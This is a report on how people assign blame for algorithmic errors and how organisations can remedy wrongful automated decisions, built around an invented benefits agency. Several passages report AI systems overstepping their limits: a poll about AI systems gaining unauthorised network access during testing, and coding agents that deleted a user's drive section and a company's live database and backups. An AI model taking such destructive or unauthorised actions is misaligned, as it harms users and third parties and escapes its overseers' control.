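People can blame an algorithm less than a person for an error and still want more done about it, as Renier and colleagues found in an experiment. They analysed answers from 709 people from Britain, Ireland and the United States, who read about John, an applicant wrongly refused a job or a mortgage by either a human or an algorithm. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

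| Reaction to the error | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Negative feelings about the outcome | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Blame | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Accountability | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Improve the algorithm, or train the human | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Stop using the algorithm, or dismiss the human | 3.38 | 2.44 |

Participants blamed the algorithm less than the human but also forgave it less. Renier and colleagues suggest that people mostly reserve both blame and forgiveness for other people. Reactions to the algorithm and the human differed in much the same way whether John suffered a little or a lot, except that when the outcome was severe, participants were less keen on training the human but just as keen on improving the algorithm.

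The last two rows help show how people view repair, which was not an option in the experiments on keeping or replacing a decision-maker. Renier's participants rated each response separately, so they could favour both repairing the algorithm and abandoning it. On average, they agreed strongly with repairing it and only slightly with stopping its use. For the human, they preferred training to dismissal, which they tended to oppose, perhaps partly out of concern for the person's livelihood.

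The clearest evidence of why blame depends on who made the decision comes from studies of discrimination. An early version of *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* reports six studies of sexism, racism and ageism in hiring. The participants included employees of Norwegian technology firms and a sample chosen to resemble the British population. People felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and the researchers attribute this to people seeing the algorithm as less prejudiced.

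The same researchers reanalysed a 2017 Pew survey in which 2,090 Americans considered a program that scored job applicants. About three-quarters would not want to apply for a job that used it, but fewer than 2 per cent of them mentioned fairness or bias as a reason. Among those who would apply, 43 per cent said the program would be fairer or less biased. Many people may therefore initially think of a hiring program as impartial, even if they dislike the idea of one.

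This belief can harm the people whom a program mistreats. Bigman and colleagues found that participants were more likely to endorse racial stereotypes after an algorithm discriminated than after a person did. If the benefits program wrongly flagged many claimants from one ethnic minority, some people might conclude that members of that minority cheat. The agency should therefore say plainly that the claimants were honest and the program was wrong, even if few people complain.

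Companies may also benefit from milder reactions to algorithms' errors. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how consumers respond to a brand after an error causes harm. Consumers responded less negatively when an algorithm had made the error than when a human had. They thought the algorithm less capable of intending and acting, so they considered it less responsible for the harm. They responded more negatively to an algorithm's error if the algorithm had human features, such as a name, if it used machine learning, or if its task was subjective or involved interacting with customers.

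These findings are compatible with harsher ratings of the error itself, because outrage depends heavily on motive and people can judge a harm serious without suspecting a bad motive. This fits the principle that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A tenant whose boiler leaks carbon monoxide doesn't think it meant any harm but still wants it switched off at once, and may also be furious with a landlord who skipped the safety check.

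### When the organisation gets the blame

In RAND's 2023 survey experiment on decisions about employment and unemployment, Americans were slightly more likely to say they would take legal action over an unfair decision if an algorithm had made it than if a human had. They also thought algorithms were more prone to error and less transparent than humans, but not consistently more biased.

RAND concludes that having no human at the centre of a decision is unlikely to protect it from an unfavourable court judgment. Suing is much harder than saying one would, and RAND notes that people also need clear rights to contest such decisions. Even so, the survey gives organisations little reason to expect fewer legal challenges when software makes the decision.

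Hospitals may face a stronger reaction. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two studies by Choi, Kim and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026. In the first, people held the hospital more responsible for injuries caused by medical care when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. They were also more likely to file complaints and consider legal action, according to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science.

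The second study compared three ways for a doctor to work with AI. In the first, the AI did the main task and the doctor had a limited supervisory role. In the second, the doctor reviewed or built on a result from the AI. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's. People held the hospital significantly less responsible under the third arrangement and were less likely to say they would complain.

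Companies have received nearly the opposite advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a summary of Srinivasan and Abi's research, recommends that after an algorithm causes harm, marketers avoid publicising human supervision of it and publicise technological supervision instead, because consumers then react less negatively. The summary acknowledges that human supervision may be effective in fixing the algorithm.

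The two results may differ because the doctor in the hospital study helped make the decision, while the humans in the marketing study supervised an algorithm. Diagnosis also requires judgement and contact with patients, and consumers were less lenient towards algorithms in subjective and interactive tasks. No experiment described here tested these explanations against each other.

Neither result justifies misdescribing who did what. If the agency hides that officers oversee its program, claimants cannot tell whom to question. A hospital that adds a doctor's signature to a diagnosis the doctor had no time to check may receive fewer complaints without making any patient safer. It also makes the doctor responsible for a decision that someone else effectively made.

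Medtech Insight's *Who is Responsible For AI Gone Wrong?* reports a survey of more than 1,000 endoscopy patients worldwide. Most agreed that hospitals and the specialists who carry out the examination are both responsible for mistakes by devices that use AI.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) examined how people divide blame among an AI system, its designers and its users. Across three studies, the 1,153 participants put a lot of blame on both designers and users. Perceived unfairness mainly increased blame for the designers, while perceived harm mainly increased blame for the users. Neither made much difference to blame for the system, which depended on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Those who did blamed it as much as the humans.

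Lima and colleagues also tested whether explaining a system's decision would direct blame towards people. A simple explanation had no effect on blame. An explanation that revealed discrimination by race or gender increased blame for the designers and users, but not for the system. The benefits agency might therefore find that publishing its wage rule changes little, but that publishing a rule based on nationality makes people blame the agency and its supplier more.

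In 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain who bears most responsibility, after reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal testing.

| Who bears most responsibility | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI | 56% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
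| The company whose systems the AI entered | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

People over 65 were somewhat more likely to blame the researchers or engineers (21 per cent), but every age group blamed the company most often. Asked about prevention, 64 per cent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage caused by their AI, and 61 per cent wanted stricter regulation of testing. Fewer supported independent audits before deployment (42 per cent) or industry self-regulation (24 per cent).

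The poll concerned a security breach rather than a wrong decision about a claimant, and the same company had built and deployed the AI. It therefore cannot show how people would divide responsibility between a benefits agency and its software supplier. Only one person in seven thought the individuals were most responsible, which suggests that sacking an engineer would not satisfy most of the public.

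### When a named person should face discipline

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, recommend treating public blame as evidence of what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of complaint. If people say they do not understand how the system reached its decision, it may lack transparency. If they say nobody could overrule it, this suggests that the organisation has given it too much authority. If they condemn the outcome as something that should never happen, the organisation's standards need review as well as the software.

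Suppose a claimant tells the agency, "The officer agreed with me but said she couldn't change it." Disciplining that officer would not address the complaint. Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece, and its categories need testing before an organisation uses them to assign responsibility, but they are a useful guide to where an investigation should start.

Investigators then need to establish what each person knew, what they had the power to change, and whether they had time to do it. Danaher's standard for retribution is high, and an employer may reasonably discipline someone for less than gross negligence. But the employer should still have to show that the person failed to do something they could reasonably have done. The table applies this test to the four-weekly mistake.

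| What the investigation finds | What should follow |
|---|---|
| An officer had the pay records and enough time, but repeatedly approved flags without opening them | Discipline for the officer |
| An officer saw only the flag and had about a minute to decide | A new review process, with no discipline for the officer |
| A programmer correctly built the monthly wage rule that the agency had requested | An examination of who approved the rule and what they knew |
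| A manager understood the complaints about four-weekly pay, could stop the program, and left it running | Discipline for the manager |
| Someone concealed failed tests or misled an auditor | Discipline for that person, whatever their rank, and possibly dismissal |

People who conceal a mistake can deserve punishment even when the mistake itself was innocent. In the Robodebt investigation, for example, both findings of serious corrupt conduct were about misleading other officials. Prejudice also clearly warrants discipline, because an officer who deliberately treats some claimants worse is doing more than passing on a fault in the program.

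Blaming a low-level operator for a system's fault leaves the fault in place. Suppose five officers each review 400 flags a day and together approve all of an agency's 2,000 wrongful suspensions in a year. In an eight-hour day, each officer has 72 seconds per flag, and the screen does not show how often the claimant is paid. A newspaper reports that a family was evicted after a wrongful suspension, and the agency dismisses the officer who approved it. The replacement has the same screen and the same 72 seconds, and will probably approve about 400 wrongful suspensions the following year, as will each of the other four officers.

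The dismissal could make the system worse. The remaining officers may stop reporting wrong flags, because doing so would reveal that they had approved similar flags. They may also protect themselves by clearing every doubtful claim, including fraudulent ones. Meanwhile, managers may tell the public that the agency has dealt with the problem.

HMRC's Child Benefit exercise shows how responsibility can shift to junior staff. The staff who suspended payments were working without an early payroll check, which had been dropped at a workshop. They might seem to be to blame for the wrong suspensions because they made every one, but punishing them would not have restored the check.

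Killoran and Park describe a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth that raises a similar question. In 2023, families of deceased patients alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. They also alleged that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. The case is ongoing.

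Even if UnitedHealth's account is correct, the reviewers may not deserve the blame for any wrongful denials. An investigator would need to know how much time they had for each case, whether they saw the doctor's reasons, and what happened to reviewers who often disagreed with the tool. If managers penalised disagreement, the reviewers had less freedom to decide than their job title suggested.

Organisations can avoid some of this confusion by naming a senior official to answer for a system before they start using it. The official needs the authority to stop the system and should receive the complaints and error rates that would justify stopping it. After an error, the official should have to explain what happened and make sure the organisation puts it right. Whether they also deserve punishment depends on what they knew and did, as it does for the officer who approved the flag.

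## Correcting the decisions already made

Repairing the system and naming someone to answer for the error do not change the old decisions. The invented benefits agency's corrected wage rule applies only to new claims, so a household that lost its housing support in March will have a fraud marker on its file until somebody removes it. Officials who open the file cannot tell that the rule behind the marker has been corrected, and may go on treating the claimant as a cheat.

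Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, argue that reform, which makes future harm less likely, cannot replace redress for the people already harmed. Organisations have a financial reason to prefer reform, because fixing a program saves money on future complaints while searching through old decisions costs money.

### The steps of a remedy

The agency first has to find the affected cases. Complaints are a poor guide, because many people who lose a payment assume that the letter is right or don't know how to object. The agency tested the repair by comparing the old program's decisions with the new one's, and it will find far more cases by doing the same for every claim the old program decided. For this it needs the data for each claim as it stood on the day of the decision. If it has overwritten last year's payroll data, officers will have to rebuild the records from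 payslips.

The search can also miss people. Suppose it finds 1,850 households, and the agency then checks a random 200 of its 3,000 other suspensions. If ten of those 200 are claimants paid every four weeks whose payroll records omitted their pay frequency, about 150 households are still missing from the list.

Next, the agency has to write to the people affected. The letter should say that the claimant did nothing wrong, that a faulty rule stopped the payment, and that the agency will correct it without the claimant having to apply. Some of the households that suffered most will have lost their homes, so the agency also needs to try phone and email.

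The agency then reopens the decisions and has to choose between paying first and checking first. For housing support, paying first is clearly better. Suppose the final list contains 2,040 households that each lost £600, and 40 of them really were hiding a second job. If each file takes half an hour, five officers working 35 hours a week will need nearly six weeks to check them all. Checking first would delay £1.2 million owed to 2,000 honest households by up to that long. Paying first would give £24,000 to households that weren't entitled to it, and the agency could recover some of that later.

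To restore what people lost, the agency has to pay the arrears, delete the fraud markers and notify every organisation that received them. It should also cancel any penalties it imposed because of the suspension.

Compensation covers the losses that remain after a decision is corrected. A claimant who paid £90 to borrow £600 for rent, plus a £40 late fee, is still £130 worse off after receiving the arrears, not counting distress. HMRC paid an average of about £63 in compensation to 51 claimants whose Child Benefit it had wrongly suspended.

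Wrong decisions about loans and admissions are harder to correct. A bank that wrongly refused a mortgage can offer one now, but the house may have gone to another buyer and interest rates may have risen. Approving every refused applicant at once would also hurt those who could not repay, so the bank should reassess them quickly and compensate those who should have had the loan. A university can rarely take a place back from the student who got it, though it could create an extra one.

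### Who should hear an appeal

Many organisations rely entirely on appeals to correct wrong decisions. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 honest households appeal and reviewers correct 90 per cent of those cases. The agency can report a high success rate on appeal, but 1,730 households are still without their money. For a known systematic error, the agency should correct every case it can find and keep appeals for people the search missed and people who dispute the result.

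Submissions to the Australian government on algorithmic decisions recognised that some people are better able than others to contest such decisions, according to an article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine. Appeals should therefore be clear and accessible, and should not be the only safeguard.

People value the chance to appeal. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants considered the outcome of a group allocation task fairer when they could correct or appeal it. It also cites research finding that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it than when a new one does. An agency that answers an appeal by running the same program again is doing something close to having the original decision-maker hear it.

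A bad appeals process can itself become a grievance. In another study that *Fair and Responsible AI* cites, social media users whose posts had been taken down or restricted complained that the instructions for appealing were unclear, that their challenges received no reply, and that they had no access to a human.

People generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that this is because people think they can influence a human more easily and so have more control over the result. In their online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This correlation fits their explanation but could have other causes.

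If the explanation is right, organisations have some reason to be cautious. A reviewer who listens can learn that a claimant is paid every four weeks, which the file may not show. But a reviewer who is open to influence may also favour claimants who write well or can bring an adviser.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed the Australian submissions, found that many called for human review but only a few mentioned that it can introduce bias, take longer, cost more and fail to scale. The paper also raises the question of whether a reviewer should be able to rely on the information that the algorithm used. At the benefits agency, a reviewer who sees only the program's monthly wage total will probably uphold the suspension, so they need the payslips as well.

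Human oversight may do little to make automated decisions seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which people considered a procedure fairer when they could contest the decision, but which found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect. This would make sense if people care mainly about being heard, since a reviewer has to consider what a claimant says, while an official who supervises the program may never speak to them.

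### Appeals and the sense of control

In a preregistered UK experiment, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Government*) tested how people react when they learn that they may be unable to challenge a government's AI. They analysed answers from 1,198 people, recruited online to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one each about tax, welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions.

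For each subject, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One described human officials doing the work as they do now, and another described AI doing routine parts of it and bringing clear benefits. The other three repeated those benefits, but each added one warning that people might be unable to contest the AI's decisions, that the government might become dependent on it, or that nobody could properly see how it worked.

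After each description, participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate their trust in government and their sense of having lost control. The second rating combined two statements, including one that "anonymous forces" beyond the participant's control made decisions affecting their life.

| Version | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to contest | 5.36 |
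| AI with benefits, but creating dependency | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to assess | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, although people felt less in control. Each warning lowered trust below its level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

Warning people that decisions are hard to contest increased their sense of lost control by 0.86 points over the version that described AI and its benefits, which is the best comparison for measuring the warning's effect. This was more than twice the increase from the AI itself. In an earlier test with 301 people, the same warning made participants less likely to agree that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state, so they had understood it as intended.

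It is less certain that the inability to appeal was what upset people. The three warnings produced almost identical scores, so perhaps any credible criticism of the AI would have had the same effect. The version about human officials did not warn that their decisions can be hard to contest, though many benefit claimants would say they are. No version described an AI with a good appeals process, so the experiment cannot show how much control one would restore. It does suggest that an organisation loses trust when people learn that they cannot challenge its system.

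### Fast recovery or thorough recovery

Once an organisation accepts that it has caused harm, it has to decide what to do first. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for AI agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. In one test case, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of a private one. The agent can delete the message, check who still has access, send the file to the right channel and explain the mistake, but it has to decide how much of this to do and in what order.

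The researchers used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. They first asked 20 people to compare pairs of plans and explain their choices. From the explanations they drew eight features on which to rate a plan:

- comprehensiveness, or how fully it dealt with the problem and all the harm;
- focus on the core problem;
- likelihood of success;
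- speed;
- prevention of a repeat;
- avoidance of new harm;
- communication with the people affected;
- respect for their choices.

A further 230 people rated both plans in a pair on every feature and chose the one they would want if they were in that situation. Li and colleagues used the resulting judgements on 1,130 pairs to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of someone choosing a plan when its other ratings stayed the same. One extra point on a five-point scale raised the odds by about 29 per cent for speed and about 28 per cent for focus, but lowered them by about 27 per cent for comprehensiveness. The other five features had no clear effect overall.

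The surprising result for comprehensiveness may mostly reflect the drawbacks of thoroughness, such as complexity. Thorough plans often seem more likely to succeed and to prevent a repeat, but the estimate holds those ratings fixed, so it excludes those advantages. The finding doesn't mean that people would reject a thorough plan that was also quick and simple.

Participants also often disagreed. Two people judged each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If raters chose each plan about half the time, they agreed on roughly 58 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Li and colleagues regard this as real disagreement about values, but some of it could equally be carelessness or difficulty in following long plans.

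Communication and respect for people's choices mattered more in scenarios about mental health support and granting access to systems, while speed mattered more in scenarios about routing city traffic.

The study did not directly measure whether people would rather stop the harm first or undo the damage, because neither was one of the eight features. Participants expressed both views in their written comments. One preferred a plan that paused content on faulty screens because it "stops more damage right away". Another, considering a case with millions of dollars at stake, wanted the plan that began to provide restitution and complained that the other plan only stopped the harm in progress. The researchers did not count how many people took each side.

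Only some of these findings apply to benefits and loans. All the participants were Americans with degrees and programming skills, judging imaginary accidents on computers, and none had lost money they needed for rent. The preference for speed probably applies to a suspended payment, where it supports paying first and checking afterwards. It applies less well to a loan, because a hasty approval can leave someone in debt.

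The low value participants placed on comprehensiveness is a bad guide for an agency with 2,000 victims. Participants chose from the point of view of one affected person, and a claimant who has already received their own rent money gains little from a search for everyone else. Households the agency has not yet found would presumably value that search much more. The agency can serve both groups by paying the people it has already identified while it continues to look for the others.

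### When nobody can undo the action

Some harm cannot be repaired. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, counting some incidents under several. They found "no effective repair" in 42 of the incidents, meaning that the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or obtain a meaningful remedy.

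In 22 of these 42 incidents, the system worked with a person at each step, and the error was usually a statement. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The false answers returned three days after they were removed. In the other 20 incidents, the agent had been working largely on its own, and the error was typically an action. A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's temporary files, and it deleted an entire section of the user's drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed.

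A company can withdraw a false statement and publish a correction because the facts are still there to be checked, although some readers will never see the correction. An action changes the facts, so reversing it requires a record of how things were before and the power to restore them. The action may have destroyed either. For example, a coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's live database and every backup on the same storage in about nine seconds.

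Other people may also have acted on the situation the error created. In another of Wang's cases, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the stranger's place when its user asked it to. Even where software can restore a place, someone else may have taken it by then and would have to lose it.

The same thing happens when a wrongful suspension leads to an eviction. The agency can find the claim and pay the arrears, but another family now lives in the flat. The suspension was easy to reverse on the day the program made it and became harder to reverse each week. Waiting a month between the flag and the suspension, as HMRC now does, gives claimants time to correct the mistake before their payments stop.

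The counts don't show that agents acting alone cause irreparable harm more often. The failure appeared in about 5 per cent of incidents at low autonomy and 8 per cent at high autonomy, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from these differences because the incident databases contain only what people reported. News outlets may be more interested in a permanently lost database than in one that an engineer restored within the hour.

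### What organisations have offered

When nobody can undo the harm, compensation is often the most an organisation can offer, and the public record suggests that few offer it. Xiao and colleagues studied responses to 1,060 incidents in a public database of harm and controversy involving AI and algorithms. They identified ten types of response by closely reading 200 incidents, then used a language model to look for these in all 1,060.

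| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Legal action | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Punishment, such as a fine or dismissal | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 11% |
| Public outcry | 9% |
| Change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

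The statements included denials and excuses as well as apologies. Xiao and colleagues count both punishment and compensation as remedies, and 15 per cent of incidents were followed by at least one of them. But a fine usually goes to the state, so the 65 incidents with compensation are the only ones in which the people harmed certainly received something. In one, a background-checking company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief over inaccurate checks. In another, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its automatic search suggestions had damaged his reputation.

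Not every incident in the database left someone with a loss that money could make good, so the 94 per cent figure is not the share of victims who went without compensation they were owed. The database also relies mainly on news reports, which can miss unpublicised settlements. The language model matched human coders only 87 per cent of the time on a test sample, so the smallest percentages are rough.

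Xiao and colleagues compared the actual responses with three theories of justice and concluded that they fell short of all three. Punitive justice requires consequences proportionate to the harm, and restorative justice starts from what the people harmed need. Transformative justice is meant to change the conditions that allowed the harm. For the benefits agency, these might mean disciplining the manager who ignored complaints, asking the households how the suspension had harmed them, and ending the practice of stopping payments before anyone has spoken to the claimant.

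None of Xiao and colleagues' ten categories of response covers searching for people who don't know they were harmed, or deciding their cases again. The researchers built the list from incidents that had led to substantial action, and found no new kinds of response when they checked 20 more. Such reviews must therefore have been rare or unreported, which fits Johnson and colleagues' finding that most owners of abandoned algorithms never reviewed their earlier decisions.

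The people harmed also had little say in what they received. They appeared in the records mainly as complainants and litigants, while companies, lawyers and courts decided whether to pay and how much. An agency that sets a flat payment of £50 without asking anyone may find that most households would have preferred a letter telling their landlord that the missed rent was the agency's fault.

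## Designing the response and testing it with the public

An agency that starts planning its response after 2,000 households have lost their rent money has to choose in a hurry, while managers defend themselves and journalists ask who will resign. Waiting for someone else to force the decision is even slower. Among the abandoned systems that Johnson and colleagues studied, those that courts or governments shut down took significantly longer to end, sometimes several years.

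The invented benefits agency can take four steps before its program checks a single claim, which leaves six for after an error.

| Step | What the agency does | Preference it serves | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch: set error thresholds | Fixes the error rates at which it will act, overall and for each group | Accuracy | Complaints reveal a pattern before the figures do |
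| Before launch: arrange a fallback | Keeps officers in practice and measures their errors | Having a person who can decide | Officers err more often than the faulty program, or a queue builds up |
| Before launch: name an owner | Gives one senior official the power to stop the program | Someone to answer for errors | The owner has to ask permission to stop it |
| Before launch: write conditions for resuming | Lists the tests a repaired program must pass | Evidence of improvement | Managers relax the tests during a pause |
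| Decide the scope | Looks for what the wrong decisions have in common | Reassurance about other decisions | New groups of victims keep appearing |
| Limit the harm | Stops the program from deciding the affected claims | Speed | Claimants still lose money to a known fault |
| Repair | Changes the rule, data or target that caused the error | Improving the program, which people favour more than stopping it | The error returns, or a new one replaces it |
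| Prove the repair | Lets outsiders choose test cases | Outside supervision | The program passes only the agency's own tests |
| Correct past cases | Reopens every affected decision and pays what it owes | A remedy without a fight | Only people who appeal get their money |
| Report | Publishes the cause, the harm and the changes | An explanation | Claimants cannot tell whether the error affected them |

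The evidence for these preferences is uneven. Experiments directly support the claim that people value accuracy, repair and visible improvement. The evidence that they want a named owner is indirect and comes from polls and studies about blame. Nobody seems to have asked the public what conditions should be met before a system is used again.

### What to settle before launch

Whether errors reach a threshold depends on how the agency calculates the error rate. If the program suspends 5,000 claims a year and 2,000 of those suspensions are wrong, the errors affect 4 per cent of the agency's 50,000 households, but 40 per cent of the people suspended. A manager who had promised to act when errors reached 5 per cent of households would have done nothing. The agency should measure errors as a share of suspensions, and do so separately for groups such as people on four-weekly pay.

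An agency that asks the public how many errors are acceptable should put the question in numbers of people, because percentages can hide how often a warning would be wrong. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany how many errors they would accept in credit scoring. On average, they would let a program miss about one in 21 defaulters and wrongly flag about 6 per cent of reliable borrowers. But only about 21 borrowers in 1,000 default, so a program that just met both limits would flag 78 people in every 1,000, of whom 58 were reliable. Few respondents can have realised that they were accepting warnings that would be wrong three times out of four.

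The error rate of the officers who would take over is a more defensible ceiling. If 5 per cent of their suspensions are wrong, the agency could check 50 of the program's suspensions each week, chosen at random, against payslips before any money stops, and investigate if six or more are wrong. A program as accurate as the officers would trigger an investigation by chance about twice a year, while one that got 15 per cent of suspensions wrong would trigger one in nearly four weeks out of five. The four-weekly fault would almost certainly trigger one in the first week it appeared.

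Reviewers also need to check claims that the system did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in America's main food benefit programme. When the AI flags only 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions meet their target for payment errors if reviewers check only the cases it flags, compared with 25 if they also review other cases in the ordinary way.

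Officers who are meant to take over when the program is paused will lose skill if they never decide claims themselves. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) includes this "skill fade" among the known hazards of automation. The agency could have officers decide a random 5 per cent of claims without seeing the program's result. This would keep them in practice and give the agency an up-to-date figure for their errors, which it needs to judge whether a pause would help.

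*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of assurance for AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It notes that one public body may do both the justifying and the scrutinising. In that case the body should at least give the two jobs to different people, because someone who has vouched for a system has a reason to explain away warnings about it.

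Organisations should write down the conditions for resuming a program before anyone is impatient to restart it. These conditions can combine tests of the repair with an initial cap on new cases, like the one HMRC set for its Child Benefit checks.

### What to do after an error

An agency can begin limiting the harm with only a rough idea of the error's scope. If three complainants are all paid every four weeks, the agency can stop suspending claimants on that pay cycle that afternoon and find the others affected later. If it cannot see what the cases have in common, it can halt all suspensions, since honest claimants will still be paid while the fraud check is stopped.

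Programmers can then fix the system while officers put things right for the people affected. A household should not have to wait for a software release to get its rent money back.

Owners skip reporting more often than any other step. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners explained publicly why they had abandoned a system. Besides its error rates, the agency should publish how many households it harmed, how many it has paid, what caused the error, and when the owner learned of it. Claimants also need a plain description of who was affected, so that households the search missed can tell that they were among them.

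### The human reviewer, a popular response that can backfire

After a scandal, an agency can promise that a person will check every decision, and few people would object. In the experiment by Sele and Chugunova, participants were asked how often a human should monitor important algorithmic decisions, and their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Most were students at a technical university in Zurich and were generally positive about technology.

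The 292 participants predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Before each of four blocks of five students, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. One group had to submit each estimate unchanged, and another could adjust it. Letting participants adjust the estimates raised the share of choices that went to the model from 66 to 73 per cent and made participants more confident in the predictions they submitted.

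Those predictions were slightly worse, with the average error rising from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw, but they were poor at picking which ones to change. They adjusted 60 per cent of the estimates with the largest errors and 64 per cent of the others. They also made smaller adjustments to the badly wrong estimates.

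An extra 0.6 points is a small loss, and the reviewers in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had little chance to do better, because they were not experts, never learned the right answers, and had only the facts the model had already used. In some settings, the greater uptake could outweigh the loss. If 7 per cent of decisions move from a human to a better algorithm while every decision gets 0.6 points worse, overall accuracy improves once the algorithm is more than about 8.6 points better than the human. In the experiment the two were equally good, so switching could not bring a gain. A benefits agency cannot count on this gain either, since claimants do not choose who checks their claims.

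Other experiments suggest that the benefit of combining people with AI depends on which is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

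Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. When sorting photographs of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

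Human reviewers also can't be relied on to correct discrimination. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow the advice when the AI had been programmed for fairness as when it had not. An agency whose program discriminates therefore needs to fix the program, even if people check its results.

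### The legal critique, and when reviewers help

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining the two can pair human slowness with a machine's rigidity, even though the lists suggest that human judgement will fill the gaps in the machine's abilities.

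"Humans in the Loop" identifies nine roles a person might play in an automated decision system. The person might correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, or take responsibility. They might also slow the process down, help people use the system, keep a job in existence, or merely show that somebody was involved. These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision only has to understand it. Someone whose role is to take the blame needs no power, which is why an agency should state that role openly.

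One of the cases closely resembles the invented agency. Michigan's MIDAS system accused people of unemployment benefit fraud and could begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human review were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not measure the effect of review alone. Review probably helped a great deal, but a process with that error rate still needs a repair.

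Crootof and colleagues argue that human reviewers help when the whole process is designed around them. American rules for automatic train control, for example, require designers to allow for operators' limited memory and attention, and to keep operators informed of what the automation is doing and why. Reviewers also need the freedom to disagree with the system. Some American doctors must consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. They may overrule it, but they risk prosecution for overprescribing if they do.

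*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people in Spain judged the guilt of defendants with help from a supposed AI that was sometimes wrong. Its mistakes lowered their accuracy, particularly when they saw its verdict before giving their own. This suggests that officials should make their own judgement before seeing the system's, but public bodies usually show the system's verdict first. The paper also cites a report that officials using RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, disagree with it 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

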